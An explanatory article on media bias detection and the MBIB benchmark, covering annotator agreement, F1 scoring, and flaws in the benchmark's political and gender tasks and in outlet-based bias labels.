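# Media bias benchmarks and what they show about political and gender bias in language models

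## Media bias detection and the two meanings of "bias" in an audit

Media bias is slanted news coverage. Journalists can slant coverage, even unintentionally, by using loaded words, leaving out facts, or covering one story and ignoring another. Media bias detection, also called media bias identification, is the computer science task of deciding whether a sentence or article is biased, and sometimes in which direction. A model that does this is called a detector. Researchers test detectors on texts already labeled for bias, for example as "biased" or "not biased". *Introducing MBIB* (Wessel, Horych and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known collection of such texts, the Media Bias Identification Benchmark, drawn from 22 datasets.

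In this field, "bias" can refer to a property of a news sentence or of the model that classifies it, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Media bias detection is the task of finding bias in the sentence. An audit checks the model for bias by testing whether it treats comparable texts, people or groups differently, such as similar sentences about the left and the right, or about women and men. A model can do well on either test and poorly on the other.

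### Kinds of media bias

In *The Media Bias Taxonomy*, Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) tried to organize the field's terminology. They reviewed 96 computer science papers from 2019 to 2022 on detecting media bias and found that researchers often used different names for nearly the same idea. Their taxonomy sorts biases largely by where they enter, and three of its categories concern the news itself.

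Linguistic bias is bias in word choice. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences about the same event: "Police dispersed the crowd after midnight" and "Police crushed a mob after midnight." The wording of the second conveys a judgment without adding any facts.

Text-level context bias comes from the context that a text includes or omits around a statement. "City spending on 'administration' rose 20% this year" may be true and still mislead if the city only moved existing spending into that category. The wording doesn't reveal this, so a detector given only the sentence has very little evidence of the bias.

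Reporting-level context bias arises when editors choose which events to cover and how much space to give them. A single sentence can't really illustrate it. "The governor opened a new bridge on Monday" is harmless on its own, and bias appears only if the paper reports every bridge that one party's governors open and none that the other party's governors open.

Political bias and gender bias describe what a slant is about, while word choice, context and selection describe how it works, so one sentence can belong under two headings. Political bias is a text's lean towards a party or ideology. For example, "The government finally caved and reduced the fee" makes the government look weak, while "responded to public concerns" would make it look attentive. The taxonomy has no separate category for political bias in texts. It uses "partisan bias" to mean readers' habit of judging a claim by how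 well it suits their own party. MBIB does have a separate task for political bias in texts.

The taxonomy defines gender bias as the dominance of one gender over others in a medium, which results in under-representation and stereotypes. This bias can appear in the wording of a single sentence. "She managed to lead the negotiation successfully" suggests surprise in a way that "He led the negotiation successfully" does not. It can also appear in how often something is mentioned across many articles. Spinde and colleagues summarise a study of Irish newspapers by Leavy, which found that articles mentioned the spouses of female politicians four times as often as those of male politicians, though any single mention might have been innocent.

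### Hand coding and Krippendorff's alpha

Scholars have studied media bias since at least the 1950s. The traditional method is hand coding, in which people read each item and assign it to a category, following written guidelines. Their work is only useful if a second reader with the same guidelines would assign roughly the same categories, so researchers need to measure agreement. In this field, they usually use Krippendorff's alpha.

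The obvious measure would be the share of items on which two annotators agree. The trouble is that people can agree by luck, and they do so often when one label is much more common than the other. Alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that the annotators produced with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items 0 or 1. Suppose the items are news sentences and 1 means "biased". Meg marks only the second and ninth sentences as biased, and Owen marks only the first, second, third and sixth.

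Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten sentences, but five of those agreements are on "not biased", the more common label, which accounts for 14 of the 20 marks. Two marks drawn at random from the 20 would differ about 44% of the time. Meg and Owen differ on 40% of the sentences, which is only slightly better than chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the annotators disagree systematically. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, repeat the customary thresholds: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. These thresholds are demanding. If Meg had marked three of the ten sentences and Owen two of the same three, they would have agreed on nine of the ten, but their alpha would have been only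 0.75.

Agreement between annotators on media bias labels is usually low. For BABE, a dataset of news sentences labeled by experts, *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) cites an alpha of 0.39 to 0.40. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers with experience in this kind of annotation marked the biased words in short news statements and reached 0.47; the two most experienced reached 0.61. In one disagreement, one annotator marked "on abortion rights" as biased, while the other two marked "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling". After discussion, all three settled on the latter two. The first annotator's choice still seems reasonable, since one side of the abortion dispute prefers the phrase "abortion rights".

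### How a detector turns a text into a label

Hand coding is slow. Spinde and colleagues found 123 datasets in the papers they reviewed, and only 21 had more than 30,000 annotations. Wessel and colleagues, who introduced MBIB, argue that there is so much material online that only automated methods can give an overview of bias across outlets. A tool that flags slanted passages might also make readers more alert to bias and help journalists check their own copy.

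Early automatic methods counted words from lists. They are easy to explain but miss most bias that depends on context. The field has largely moved to language models, which researchers use in two ways.

The first is the fine-tuned classifier. It starts as a pre-trained model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words in a huge body of text. The program splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adjusts every token's numbers based on the other tokens, so "mob" after "crushed" gets different numbers than "mob" after "flash". A small final layer converts the result into a probability that the sentence is biased, such as 0.83. The classifier labels the sentence "biased" if that probability exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5.

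Fine-tuning gives the final number its meaning. Researchers run labelled sentences through the model, measure how far each probability is from the label, and adjust the model's internal weights to reduce the error. The model learns whatever distinguishes the biased sentences from the unbiased ones. Ideally this is slanted language, but if most of the biased sentences in the training data are about immigration, the model may partly learn to detect that topic. Some teams add a step before fine-tuning. For example, DA-RoBERTa, a detector of biased word choice described in *Decoding News Bias* (2025), had extra pre-training on text from the domain.

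The second way is to prompt a large language model without changing its weights. This is called zero-shot use when the prompt contains an instruction but no labelled examples. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, the full text of an article and told it to choose left, right, center or uncertain and print only that label on a new line. The model computes a probability for each possible next token and produces a likely one, and the researchers take the word it prints as the bias label. A prompted model can also give reasons. BiasScanner, another tool that *Decoding News Bias* mentions, picks out biased sentences in an article and attaches an explanation to each.

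A fine-tuned classifier's notion of bias comes from the labels of particular annotators, while a prompted model's comes from the wording of the instruction and whatever its training text associated with words like "left" and "biased". This difference affects how each of them fails. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) points out that trained classifiers often do worse on texts unlike their training data, which is a reason to try language models instead, but that language models bring their own political biases to the labelling. Both approaches remain useful. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) compared both with human labels of political bias in news articles. RoBERTa came closest to the human labels among the fine-tuned models, and a GPT model used zero-shot had the strongest agreement overall.

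### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a detector by running it on labelled texts and sorting the results into a confusion table. In an invented test, for example, annotators have labelled 40 of 100 sentences as biased.

| | Detector: biased | Detector: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: biased | 36 | 4 |
| Annotators: not biased | 10 | 50 |

Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were right. It raised 46 alarms and 36 were right, so precision is 36/46, or 0.78. Recall is the share of the biased sentences that it caught: 36/40, or 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

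F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.84

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, which makes it harder to inflate than an ordinary average. If 40% of the sentences in a test are biased, a detector that calls every sentence biased has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.40. The ordinary average of those is 0.70, while the F1 score is 0.57. Since a detector with no skill can score 0.57 on this test, a reported F1 means little unless the reader knows what share of the test texts were biased.

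This calculation doesn't include the 50 neutral sentences that the detector correctly left unflagged. Many papers therefore compute F1 a second time with "not biased" as the class to find (0.88 in the example) and average the two scores, which gives 0.86. Most papers call this class-averaged F1 "macro F1", but the name has other meanings. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) analyses two different formulas that share it, and in MBIB, Wessel and colleagues use it for a dataset-averaged F1, the average of one F1 score from each source dataset. "Macro" scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

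### An accurate detector that is itself biased

Lin and colleagues call media bias detection "text-oriented" because it studies the article, and the analysis of a language model's bias "system-oriented" because it studies the model. The confusion table above does not show whether the model is biased. To see why, suppose that half of the 100 sentences were about Party A and half about Party B, with 20 biased and 30 neutral sentences in each half, and that the errors were distributed as shown below.

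| | Biased sentences missed | Neutral sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 2 of 20 | 1 of 30 |
| Party B | 2 of 20 | 9 of 30 |

Together, these make up the 4 misses and 10 false alarms in the first table, so the F1 score is still 0.84. Yet the detector wrongly flags 3% of fair sentences about Party A and 30% of fair sentences about Party B. This difference is called an error-rate gap. A news site that screened its articles with this detector would treat fair reporting about Party B more harshly while quoting a good score for its software. A detector can also be useless without having an error-rate gap. If it labeled sentences by coin toss, its error rates would be the same for both parties in the long run.

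*Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a news analysis tool whose developers asked its language model to explain the political lean it assigned to articles. The model drew on associations from outside the text, linking climate change and women's healthcare with the Democrats, and immigration and crime with the Republicans, whatever the article argued. A model using this shortcut could score decently where topic and lean tend to go together, but it would mislabel an article that argued for more immigration.

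A model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at a label, so this evidence is only suggestive. A stronger test would use counterfactual pairs, texts that differ in a single attribute, such as the name of the party, and check whether the label changes. The developers also argue that differences between labels on articles about the same event remain informative even if individual labels are inaccurate. That seems right for errors that depend only on the topic. If the model rates every immigration story too far to the right by the same amount, the error cancels when two of them are compared. An error that depends on who is speaking, or on which side an article takes, would not cancel.

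Audits that count errors measure them against the annotators' judgments, which can themselves be biased. Spinde and colleagues describe the hostile media phenomenon, the tendency of partisans to see coverage as slanted against them. In the classic demonstration, pro-Arab and pro-Israeli viewers watched US news programmes about Israel's move into West Beirut, and each group thought the coverage favoured the other. If most of the annotators in the invented test had supported one party, the detector might have been correct on some of the nine sentences about Party B that were counted as false alarms.

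## How the MBIB benchmark was built and what its political and gender tasks contain

Most teams that build a media bias detector test it on one dataset, often their own, which makes it hard to tell whether a model that detects loaded words would also detect sexism. Wessel and colleagues built MBIB as a shared test. They modeled it on SuperGLUE, a benchmark for general language understanding, but could not use one dataset per task as SuperGLUE does, because no media bias dataset was both large and broad enough to represent a whole task. Each MBIB task therefore combines several datasets, whose creators had different ideas of bias and in some cases were not studying news. Most of the oddities in the political and gender tasks come from these differences between datasets.

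### From 322 papers to 22 datasets

Wessel and colleagues began with 322 publications on media bias from the literature review by Spinde and colleagues. To become a task, a kind of bias had to count as media bias when it appeared in news coverage and be either a category in the review's taxonomy or a separate research field of some importance to society. Twelve candidates qualified, but they dropped three. Group bias was an umbrella term for biases already included, framing effects overlapped with linguistic bias, and only one publication dealt with religious bias. The nine remaining tasks cover political, gender, racial, linguistic and cognitive bias, both kinds of context bias (text-level and reporting-level), fake news and hate speech.

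The same publications led them to 115 datasets, to which they applied six filters.

| Reason for exclusion | Datasets removed |
|---|---|
| Inaccessible or unlabelled | 44 |
| Not in English | 2 |
| Fewer than 700 items | 10 |
| Insufficient quality | 17 |
| Impossible to convert to the common format | 5 |
| Belonging to a task outside MBIB | 15 |

That left 22 datasets. The most common reason for exclusion was unavailability, which ruled out 41 datasets, and three more had no labels. Wessel and colleagues set the minimum size at 700 items after looking through the collection, where the smallest dataset they still considered good had 751. The quality filter is the most open to dispute. They judged by hand how openly the makers had described a dataset, how varied its sources were, how much it overlapped with others and whether the annotators had any training. They acknowledge that other selections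 are possible. They also kept BIGNEWS, which was labelled without anyone reading the texts, although they expect its labels to be noisy.

MBIB defines nine tasks but has data for only eight, because no dataset on reporting-level context bias passed the filters. Of the six datasets that addressed it, five were not public and the sixth had no labels. MBIB scores therefore do not measure whether a detector can identify which stories an outlet chooses not to run.

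Only nine of the 22 datasets contain news articles, while eleven contain social media posts. Some datasets belong to several tasks. RedditBias, for example, appears under linguistic bias, hate speech, gender bias and racial bias.

### The political datasets

BIGNEWS is the largest of the three political datasets. In *POLITICS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built it to train a language model that would learn about ideology by comparing articles on the same story from opposing outlets. They used two web archives to collect pages from 11 popular US outlets, dated January 2000 to June 2021. They sorted the outlets into left, center and right using news-source ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The left group contains Daily Kos, HuffPost, CNN, the Washington Post and the New York Times; the center group contains USA Today, the Associated Press and The Hill; and the right group contains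 the Washington Times, Fox News and Breitbart.

No annotator labelled these articles individually. Each article has an outlet label, which is a bias label copied from its publisher's rating. Whether such labels are valid is a separate problem. Liu and colleagues knew that a model might learn to recognise the outlet instead of the slant, so they masked every mention of an outlet's own name and deleted opening and closing paragraphs that contained its stock sentences. A model might still recognise an outlet by its house style, which is harder to remove. They also trained a classifier to discard pages that were not about politics. It was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so some of the remaining articles are presumably not about politics.

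The cleaned collection has 3,689,229 articles. Liu and colleagues removed articles until left, center and right had almost equal numbers, which left 2,331,552. Wessel and colleagues list exactly that number of items for BIGNEWS. They describe the items as sentences, but the match suggests that each item is a full article or the only excerpt from one. Average article length ranges from 426 words at The Hill to 803 at the Washington Post.

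The second dataset, UsVsThem, comes from research on populism. In *Us vs. Them*, Huguet Cabot, Abadi and colleagues (2021) studied how people talk about groups they see as outsiders. They chose six groups: immigrants, refugees, Muslims, Jews, liberals and conservatives. They collected Reddit comments of 30 to 250 words that replied directly to a shared news article, where both the headline and the comment mentioned one of the groups. They sampled 300 comments for each combination of group and outlet rating, 9,000 in all.

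Crowdworkers then labelled each comment's language towards the group in question as supportive, neutral, critical or discriminatory. The researchers removed unreliable workers and comments on which workers agreed too little, which left 6,861 comments (MBIB has 6,863). They combined each comment's labels into a score from 0 for supportive to 1 for discriminatory, with neutral at one third and critical at two thirds.

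This score measures hostility towards a group, not political slant. One commenter raged at a system that makes three-year-olds represent themselves in immigration court. The comment is strongly one-sided, but it scores only 0.02 because it takes the immigrants' side. Another commenter hoped for a civil war and wrote that conservatives "have every right to revolt", and that comment scored 0.071. Huguet Cabot and colleagues split their own data into critical and discriminatory comments (56% of the total) and neutral and supportive ones. Under any similar cut-off, both of these comments count as "not biased" in MBIB's political task.

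The third dataset comes from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions that included a 2019 task to recognise hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) news. According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry, *hyperpartisan_news_detection*, the data has two parts. In the first, crowdworkers judged individual articles, and the organisers kept only those on which the workers agreed, including 645 for training. In the second, each article has the label that BuzzFeed journalists or the website Media Bias/Fact Check gave its outlet.

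It is not clear which part MBIB uses. Wessel and colleagues list 9,783 sentences and credit the labels to three annotators, which seems to match the first part. But they also write that they merged the dataset's "left" and "right" labels, whereas the crowdworkers' labels were only yes or no.

Sar and Roy (2024) prompted a language model with political texts from MBIB's public version, which leaves out BIGNEWS, and mention in *Navigating Nuance* that some of the texts are a single word long. UsVsThem texts have at least 30 words, so the one-word texts almost certainly come from SemEval articles that someone cut into pieces. Sar and Roy also reproduce a sentence marked "biased" that only relays a report about a Justice Department official's wife and her work for an opposition research firm, and one marked "unbiased" about a celebrity's apology for a quarrel on social media. These labels make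 more sense if each piece inherited the label of the whole article or of the outlet. If the labels came from outlets, practically all the news in the political task carries outlet labels.

### The gender datasets

RedditBias began as a tool for auditing chatbots, and its gender portion is the most carefully documented of the four datasets in this task. To build *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) listed words for women, such as "mothers", "wife" and "niece", and stereotypes, such as "nurse" and "secretary". They searched Reddit for every pairing of the two and kept comments shorter than 150 characters. Three annotators then marked whether each comment expressed a negative stereotype. They also judged a window of seven words on either side of the word for the group, because a harmless comment can contain a biased phrase. For example, the invented comment "He thinks women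 are useless" criticises the man, but it contains the biased phrase "women are useless".

The three annotators divided the comments among themselves, so nearly every label is one person's judgment. To check agreement, a fourth annotator labelled 100 comments, 20 for each of the five kinds of bias in the dataset. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 for whole comments, which is high for this field but slightly below the customary minimum of 0.67. Only 20 of the 100 comments came from the gender portion. That portion has 2,976 labelled comments, although Wessel and colleagues list 3,000, and 2,081 of them (70%) are labelled biased.

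The search terms determine what kind of sexism such a dataset can contain. Barikeri and colleagues paired stereotypes only with words for the disadvantaged group, so the gender comments are about women. A detector trained on them could learn to treat sentences about women as likely to be biased, and the dataset has no matching comments about men to reveal the mistake.

*Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of sexism from psychology, where questionnaires have long measured sexist attitudes by asking people whether they agree with certain statements. The team gathered 941 of these statements and removed duplicates and any that were too specific to a country, a religion or the reader's own gender. This left 764, of which 536 were sexist and 228 were not.

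From the best-known questionnaires they derived four kinds of sexist content:

- expectations about how women or men should behave
- stereotypes and comparisons
- endorsements of inequality
- denials that inequality exists, together with rejections of feminism

Questionnaires capture opinions, such as the belief that women are inferior, but not insults, so the team added categories for sexist phrasing. A gendered slur, for example, can be sexist in a message that expresses no view about women in general. Crowdworkers trained on these categories then labelled the questionnaire statements, tweets from older datasets and a new set of tweets.

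The crowdworkers also rewrote sexist texts to make them non-sexist, changing as few words as possible. For example, they might change "women are worse drivers" to "women are not worse drivers". A classifier that relies only on the words "women" and "drivers" will misclassify one of the two sentences. Wessel and colleagues list the dataset as 13,634 tweets, although the material Samory and colleagues describe also includes the questionnaire statements and these rewritten texts.

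As a check, five crowdworkers judged each questionnaire statement, and their majority agreed with the psychologists on 743 of the 764. The 21 exceptions mostly expressed sexism against men or "benevolent" sexism, such as the idea that women are pure and need protection. Although 21 statements are not many, crowdworkers probably label hostility towards women as sexism more reliably than they do condescension towards women or contempt for men.

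The other two datasets are harder to assess. RtGender, a corpus for studying how people respond differently to women and men, supplies 15,351 texts from Facebook, Reddit, the fitness network Fitocracy and the online talk publisher TED. Crowdworkers gave each text what Wessel and colleagues call a "gender perception label", which has several categories. Wessel and colleagues do not explain which of these categories count as biased, although RtGender is the largest dataset in the task.

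The smallest dataset has 1,136 statements of the kind people make at work, some sexist and some harmless, each with a yes-or-no label. One of them is "For a woman that is good." Wessel and colleagues give the dataset's source as news articles and quotes in one place and as Reddit in another. They also say in one place that trained annotators labelled it and in another that its creators did.

| Dataset | Texts | Original label | Items in MBIB | Share of task |
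|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Political task** | | | | |
| BIGNEWS | News articles | Left, center or right | 2,331,552 | 99.3% |
| SemEval | News text | Hyperpartisan, several categories | 9,783 | 0.4% |
| UsVsThem | Reddit comments | Hostility to a group, 0 to 1 | 6,863 | 0.3% |
| **Gender task** | | | | |
| RtGender | Social media | Gender perception, several categories | 15,351 | 46.3% |
| Call me sexist, but | Tweets | Sexism, continuous scale | 13,634 | 41.2% |
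| RedditBias | Reddit comments | Biased or not | 3,000 | 9.1% |
| Workplace sexism | Statements | Biased or not | 1,136 | 3.4% |

Even if every workplace statement came from a newspaper, about 97% of the gender task would still be social media. These posts include insults to women that newspapers do not print, and they rarely show newspaper habits such as mentioning a female politician's husband. The task also cannot test for under-representation, which is half of the taxonomy's definition of gender bias, because each label applies to a single statement. A high score therefore shows that a detector can find sexist remarks, but not whether it can find gender bias in news coverage.

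### Reducing everything to two labels

To combine these datasets, Wessel and colleagues gave every text a label of 0 for unbiased or 1 for biased. A single model can then train on all of them without a separate final layer for each labelling scheme. They converted numerical labels using a threshold, following the dataset's creators where possible, and sorted labels with several categories into two groups. They also removed hashtags and emoticons to bring the social media posts closer to the format of news.

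In the political task, the labels "left" and "right" both became "biased", and "center" became "unbiased". Two of the examples that Wessel and colleagues print for this task come from BIGNEWS, and both became "biased" in the conversion. One, originally labeled "right", praises a politician's "fiscally prudent" approach. The other, originally labeled "left", reports that German voters "have also begun to question austerity".

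An audit for political fairness needs the direction of each article's slant. If one detector caught 90% of the articles from left-leaning outlets and 60% of those from right-leaning outlets, while another caught 75% of each, both would have a recall of 75% on BIGNEWS, because it has almost equal numbers of the two (779,499 from the left and 779,859 from the right). Wessel and colleagues kept the original labels in an extra field, which would let a user separate the two sides. The public version doesn't allow this, as the *Dataset Card for Media-Bias-Identification-Benchmark* by Media Bias Group, the research group behind MBIB, lists only the text and the 0 or 1 label.

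The conversion also changes what a detector has to learn. BIGNEWS articles are now labeled "unbiased" if they appeared in USA Today, the Associated Press or The Hill, and "biased" if they appeared in one of the other eight outlets. An even-handed report from the New York Times or Fox News is therefore labeled biased.

### The same articles in two tasks

BIGNEWS makes up 99.3% of the political task and 99.5% of the cognitive bias task, where the only other dataset is Liar, a collection of 12,835 political claims with verdicts from fact-checkers. Wessel and colleagues define cognitive bias quite differently from political bias, as something that readers introduce when they choose which articles to read and which sources to trust. Neither dataset contains any information about readers, and an outlet's political rating seems unlikely to measure their habits.

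In practice, the political and cognitive bias tasks are the same. The best scores on all the texts together are 0.7041 for political bias and 0.7044 for cognitive bias, as one would expect from testing the same model twice on nearly the same articles. Wessel and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle with both kinds of bias therefore largely reflects one difficulty, which is telling articles from three outlets apart from those of eight others.

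The gender task has no such dominant source, though RtGender and "Call me sexist, but" together supply almost 88% of it.

### The full and base versions

MBIB has two versions because copyright prevents the public release of two of its 22 datasets, BIGNEWS and a corpus of online harassment. Wessel and colleagues used the full version, with all 22 datasets, for their experiments. Anyone can download the base version, which has the 20 datasets that can be released.

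Even the full version may vary between users. Wessel and colleagues instruct users to obtain some of the raw data themselves and then run a script that assembles whatever data it finds. One dataset requires access to Twitter's API, and the script skips that dataset if the user doesn't have access.

Without BIGNEWS, the political task, which had more than two million texts, is left with only SemEval and UsVsThem. The cognitive bias task is left with only Liar, so it tests whether a model can recognise false claims. The example on the dataset card, labelled 1 for biased, is a claim that a bill would "require military hospitals to provide abortions on demand". Fact-checkers may well have found this claim false, but it has nothing to do with how readers choose their news.

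Sar and Roy counted 17,704 political texts in the base version, 8,852 in each class, which matches the 17,700 political rows (to the nearest hundred) in Media Bias Group's *mbib-base* repository. But the published sizes of the two sources, SemEval and UsVsThem, add up to only 16,646. The extra 1,058 texts are puzzling because Wessel and colleagues balanced the classes, a step that normally discards texts.

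One possible explanation is that they balanced the classes by repeating texts from the smaller one. The gender task doesn't fit this, because the base version has only about 17,900 gender texts against a published total of 33,121. All four gender datasets are public, so the shortfall suggests they discarded some texts. The racial bias task is stranger still, with 9,790 rows in the base version against a published total of 2,371. That total is also an addition error, since the two datasets listed under it sum to 3,371.

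The upload history of Media Bias Group's *mbib-base* (2023) begins in February 2023, five months before Wessel and colleagues presented their paper. The files may therefore reflect an earlier state of the collection, which may explain part of the confusion.

These discrepancies matter when researchers compare results. Wen and Younes (2024) tested models on six MBIB tasks in *ChatGPT v.s. Media Bias*, and their gender data contain 40,092 texts, more than either the published total or the base version. Sar and Roy tested their language model on the base version and then compared it with a classifier that Wessel and colleagues had tested on the full one. Both scores are reported for MBIB's political task, but more than 99% of the texts used to test the classifier are missing from the base version.

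### Balancing, folds and two F1 scores

Two thirds of the articles in BIGNEWS are "biased" after the conversion, because two of its three categories received that label. Wessel and colleagues therefore balanced each task so that half of its texts are biased. This prevents a classifier from doing well by favouring the more common label. However, a detector that flags every text as biased gets an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced data, and the best political scores are only slightly higher, at 0.70 to 0.71.

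A balanced test also makes a detector look more precise than it would be on ordinary news. A detector that catches 70% of biased sentences and wrongly flags 30% of fair ones has a precision of 0.70 on a balanced test, meaning that 70% of the sentences it flags are biased. If only 100 of every 1,000 sentences in a newspaper are biased, it will flag 70 of those and 270 fair ones, so its precision falls to 0.21.

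Wessel and colleagues tested models with stratified five-fold cross-validation. They divided each task's texts into five parts with the same proportion of biased texts, trained a model on four parts, tested it on the fifth and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They then averaged the five results, which reduces the influence of a lucky split. But they do not mention keeping articles from one outlet in the same part, so a classifier that has learned Breitbart's style during training will probably be tested on other Breitbart articles.

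MBIB reports two F1 scores for each task. The "macro" score is the average of the F1 scores on the task's datasets, and the "micro" score is a single F1 calculated on all the task's test texts together. The two can differ widely, as in the invented example below, where F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

| | Texts | Hits | Misses | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dataset | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 |
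| Small dataset | 20 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Both pooled | 1,020 | 402 | 108 | 102 | 0.79 |

The pooled F1 is 0.79, and the detector's failure on the small dataset barely affects it. The dataset-averaged F1 is (0.80 + 0.29) ÷ 2, or 0.54.

This happened in the cognitive bias task. The classifier with the best pooled score, 0.7044, had a dataset-averaged score of only 0.4995. Since BIGNEWS almost entirely determines the pooled score, the classifier's F1 on BIGNEWS must have been about 0.70, and its F1 on Liar must then have been about 0.30. (Media Bias Group's dataset card gives these two scores to linguistic bias instead. It seems to have swapped two rows, because linguistic bias doesn't include BIGNEWS and has no reason to match the political score so closely.)

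The dataset-averaged score has the opposite weakness, because it gives small datasets as much weight as large ones. In the political task, UsVsThem supplies 0.3% of the texts but a third of the score. In the gender task, the workplace statements supply 3.4% of the texts but a quarter of the score, and each fold tests the model on fewer than 230 of them, so a few lucky guesses can change the result. Balancing doesn't help, because Wessel and colleagues balanced whole tasks, not the datasets within them. RedditBias may still contain mostly biased texts and another dataset mostly unbiased ones, so a detector with no skill would get different F1 scores on them.

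MBIB averages the scores of its eight tasks into two overall media bias scores, one pooled and one dataset-averaged. Because each task counts equally and BIGNEWS dominates two of them, about a quarter of the overall pooled score depends on the ratings of 11 American news outlets.

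## Political labels taken from the rating of the outlet

Outlet labels are popular because they take little work to produce. Judging the political lean of an article takes time and some knowledge of politics, but a researcher who finds Breitbart listed as "right" can download 100,000 Breitbart articles and label them all "right" without reading any. Machine learning researchers call this distant supervision. It produced the labels in BIGNEWS, and therefore almost all the labels in MBIB's political task. It also produced most of the labels for the 2019 SemEval competition on hyperpartisan news. In *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) had people read 1,273 articles and labelled another 754,000 by publisher.

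An outlet label is only correct if the outlet's rating is right and the article shares the outlet's lean.

### How three organisations rate outlets

According to *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024), research on bias and misinformation relies heavily on AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media. All three raters are American.

AllSides, a company that publishes news roundups from the left, center and right, lists over 2,400 rated sources on its *Media Bias* page. In its blind surveys, people from across the political spectrum rate an outlet's content without knowing where it comes from. In its editorial reviews, a politically mixed panel scores the outlet from −6 to +6, and scores between −0.99 and +0.99 count as center. The panel can override its average if everyone present agrees on another number. Some outlets get only an independent review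 by one person, which AllSides calls its "lowest level of analysis".

These methods can give different ratings for the same outlet. In 2020, AllSides rated The Epoch Times as right, but just under 65% of survey respondents rated it as center. AllSides then held an editorial review and changed the rating to lean right.

Ratings can also change abruptly. AllSides (2026) introduced a faster review in which six people independently rate 15 headlines and seven articles. The first outlet reviewed this way, The Bulwark, moved from "lean right" to "left". The three articles AllSides cites as examples of left bias all criticise Donald Trump or his policies, so the new rating may partly reflect opposition to him. A dataset built on the old rating would have labelled every Bulwark article "right".

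Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website whose reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories per outlet. According to MBFC's *Methodology*, they score the outlet from −10 to +10 on four scales and take a weighted average. The economic system it promotes counts for 35%, its social values for 35%, the balance of its news reporting for 15% and its editorials for 15%. MBFC could still rate an outlet "left" if its news reporting were perfectly balanced. If the outlet scored −7.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values and −5 on editorials, its total would be −6.0, well inside that category.

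MBFC introduced these weights in January 2025, so older datasets use ratings from an earlier method. It also asks researchers to apply its ratings only to sources, which rules out using them to label individual articles.

*Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) objects that MBFC describes its bias scale with seven categories in one place and five in another. It also points out that MBFC's credibility score includes the bias rating. An outlet gets three credibility points for being "least biased" and only one for being left or right, so if a researcher used these scores to show that partisan outlets are less credible, the result would come partly from the scoring formula.

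Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles first. At least one left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning analyst score each article from −42 to +42 (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026, *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*). If the scores span more than eight points, the analysts discuss them, and if the gap is still too wide, a second panel takes over. An outlet needs at least 15 rated articles.

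This is the most careful of the three procedures, but its outlet scores are a poor guide to ordinary news reports. Ad Fontes chooses prominent articles, partly because publishers often promote their most opinionated work, and gives strongly biased articles extra weight. Otero and colleagues write that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal skew left and right "due in large part to their opinion section content". A news report from either paper would then receive a label based largely on the paper's opinion pieces.

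A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the outlet may be factual, apolitical or committed to centrist positions, or it may publish a mixture of far-left and far-right material. MBIB relabels "center" as "unbiased", which fits only some of these cases.

### How far the ratings agree

The raters mostly agree on an outlet's general direction. Kiesel and colleagues compared MBFC's list with one by BuzzFeed journalists. Each list covered several hundred publishers, and the two differed on only nine. For *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), two research assistants scored 15 articles from each of eight outlets. The outlets' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with Ad Fontes' ratings and 0.92 with MBFC's, which were numerical for only seven of the outlets. Both correlations are high, but eight outlets is a small sample. *High level of agreement across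 different news domain quality ratings* (2022) found high correlations among six sets of ratings, but those ratings measure news quality, not political lean.

High correlations are weak evidence about outlets near a boundary, where researchers make their own choices about labels. *Analyzing Political Bias and Unfairness in News Articles* (2020) counts an outlet as neutral even if Ad Fontes rates it as skewing left or right. The New York Times might well be neutral under that rule, but BIGNEWS labels it left.

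Some critics object to rating outlets for bias at all. Joan Donovan, a journalism professor quoted in CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025), compares the organisations that do so to "a referee in a game that has very few rules". The same article reports that AllSides now gets most of its revenue from services to clients such as Newsweek and the Associated Press, both of which it rates. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* responds to attacks from The Young Turks on the left and the Media Research Center on the right. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of fairness, since partisans tend to see even neutral judgments as hostile.

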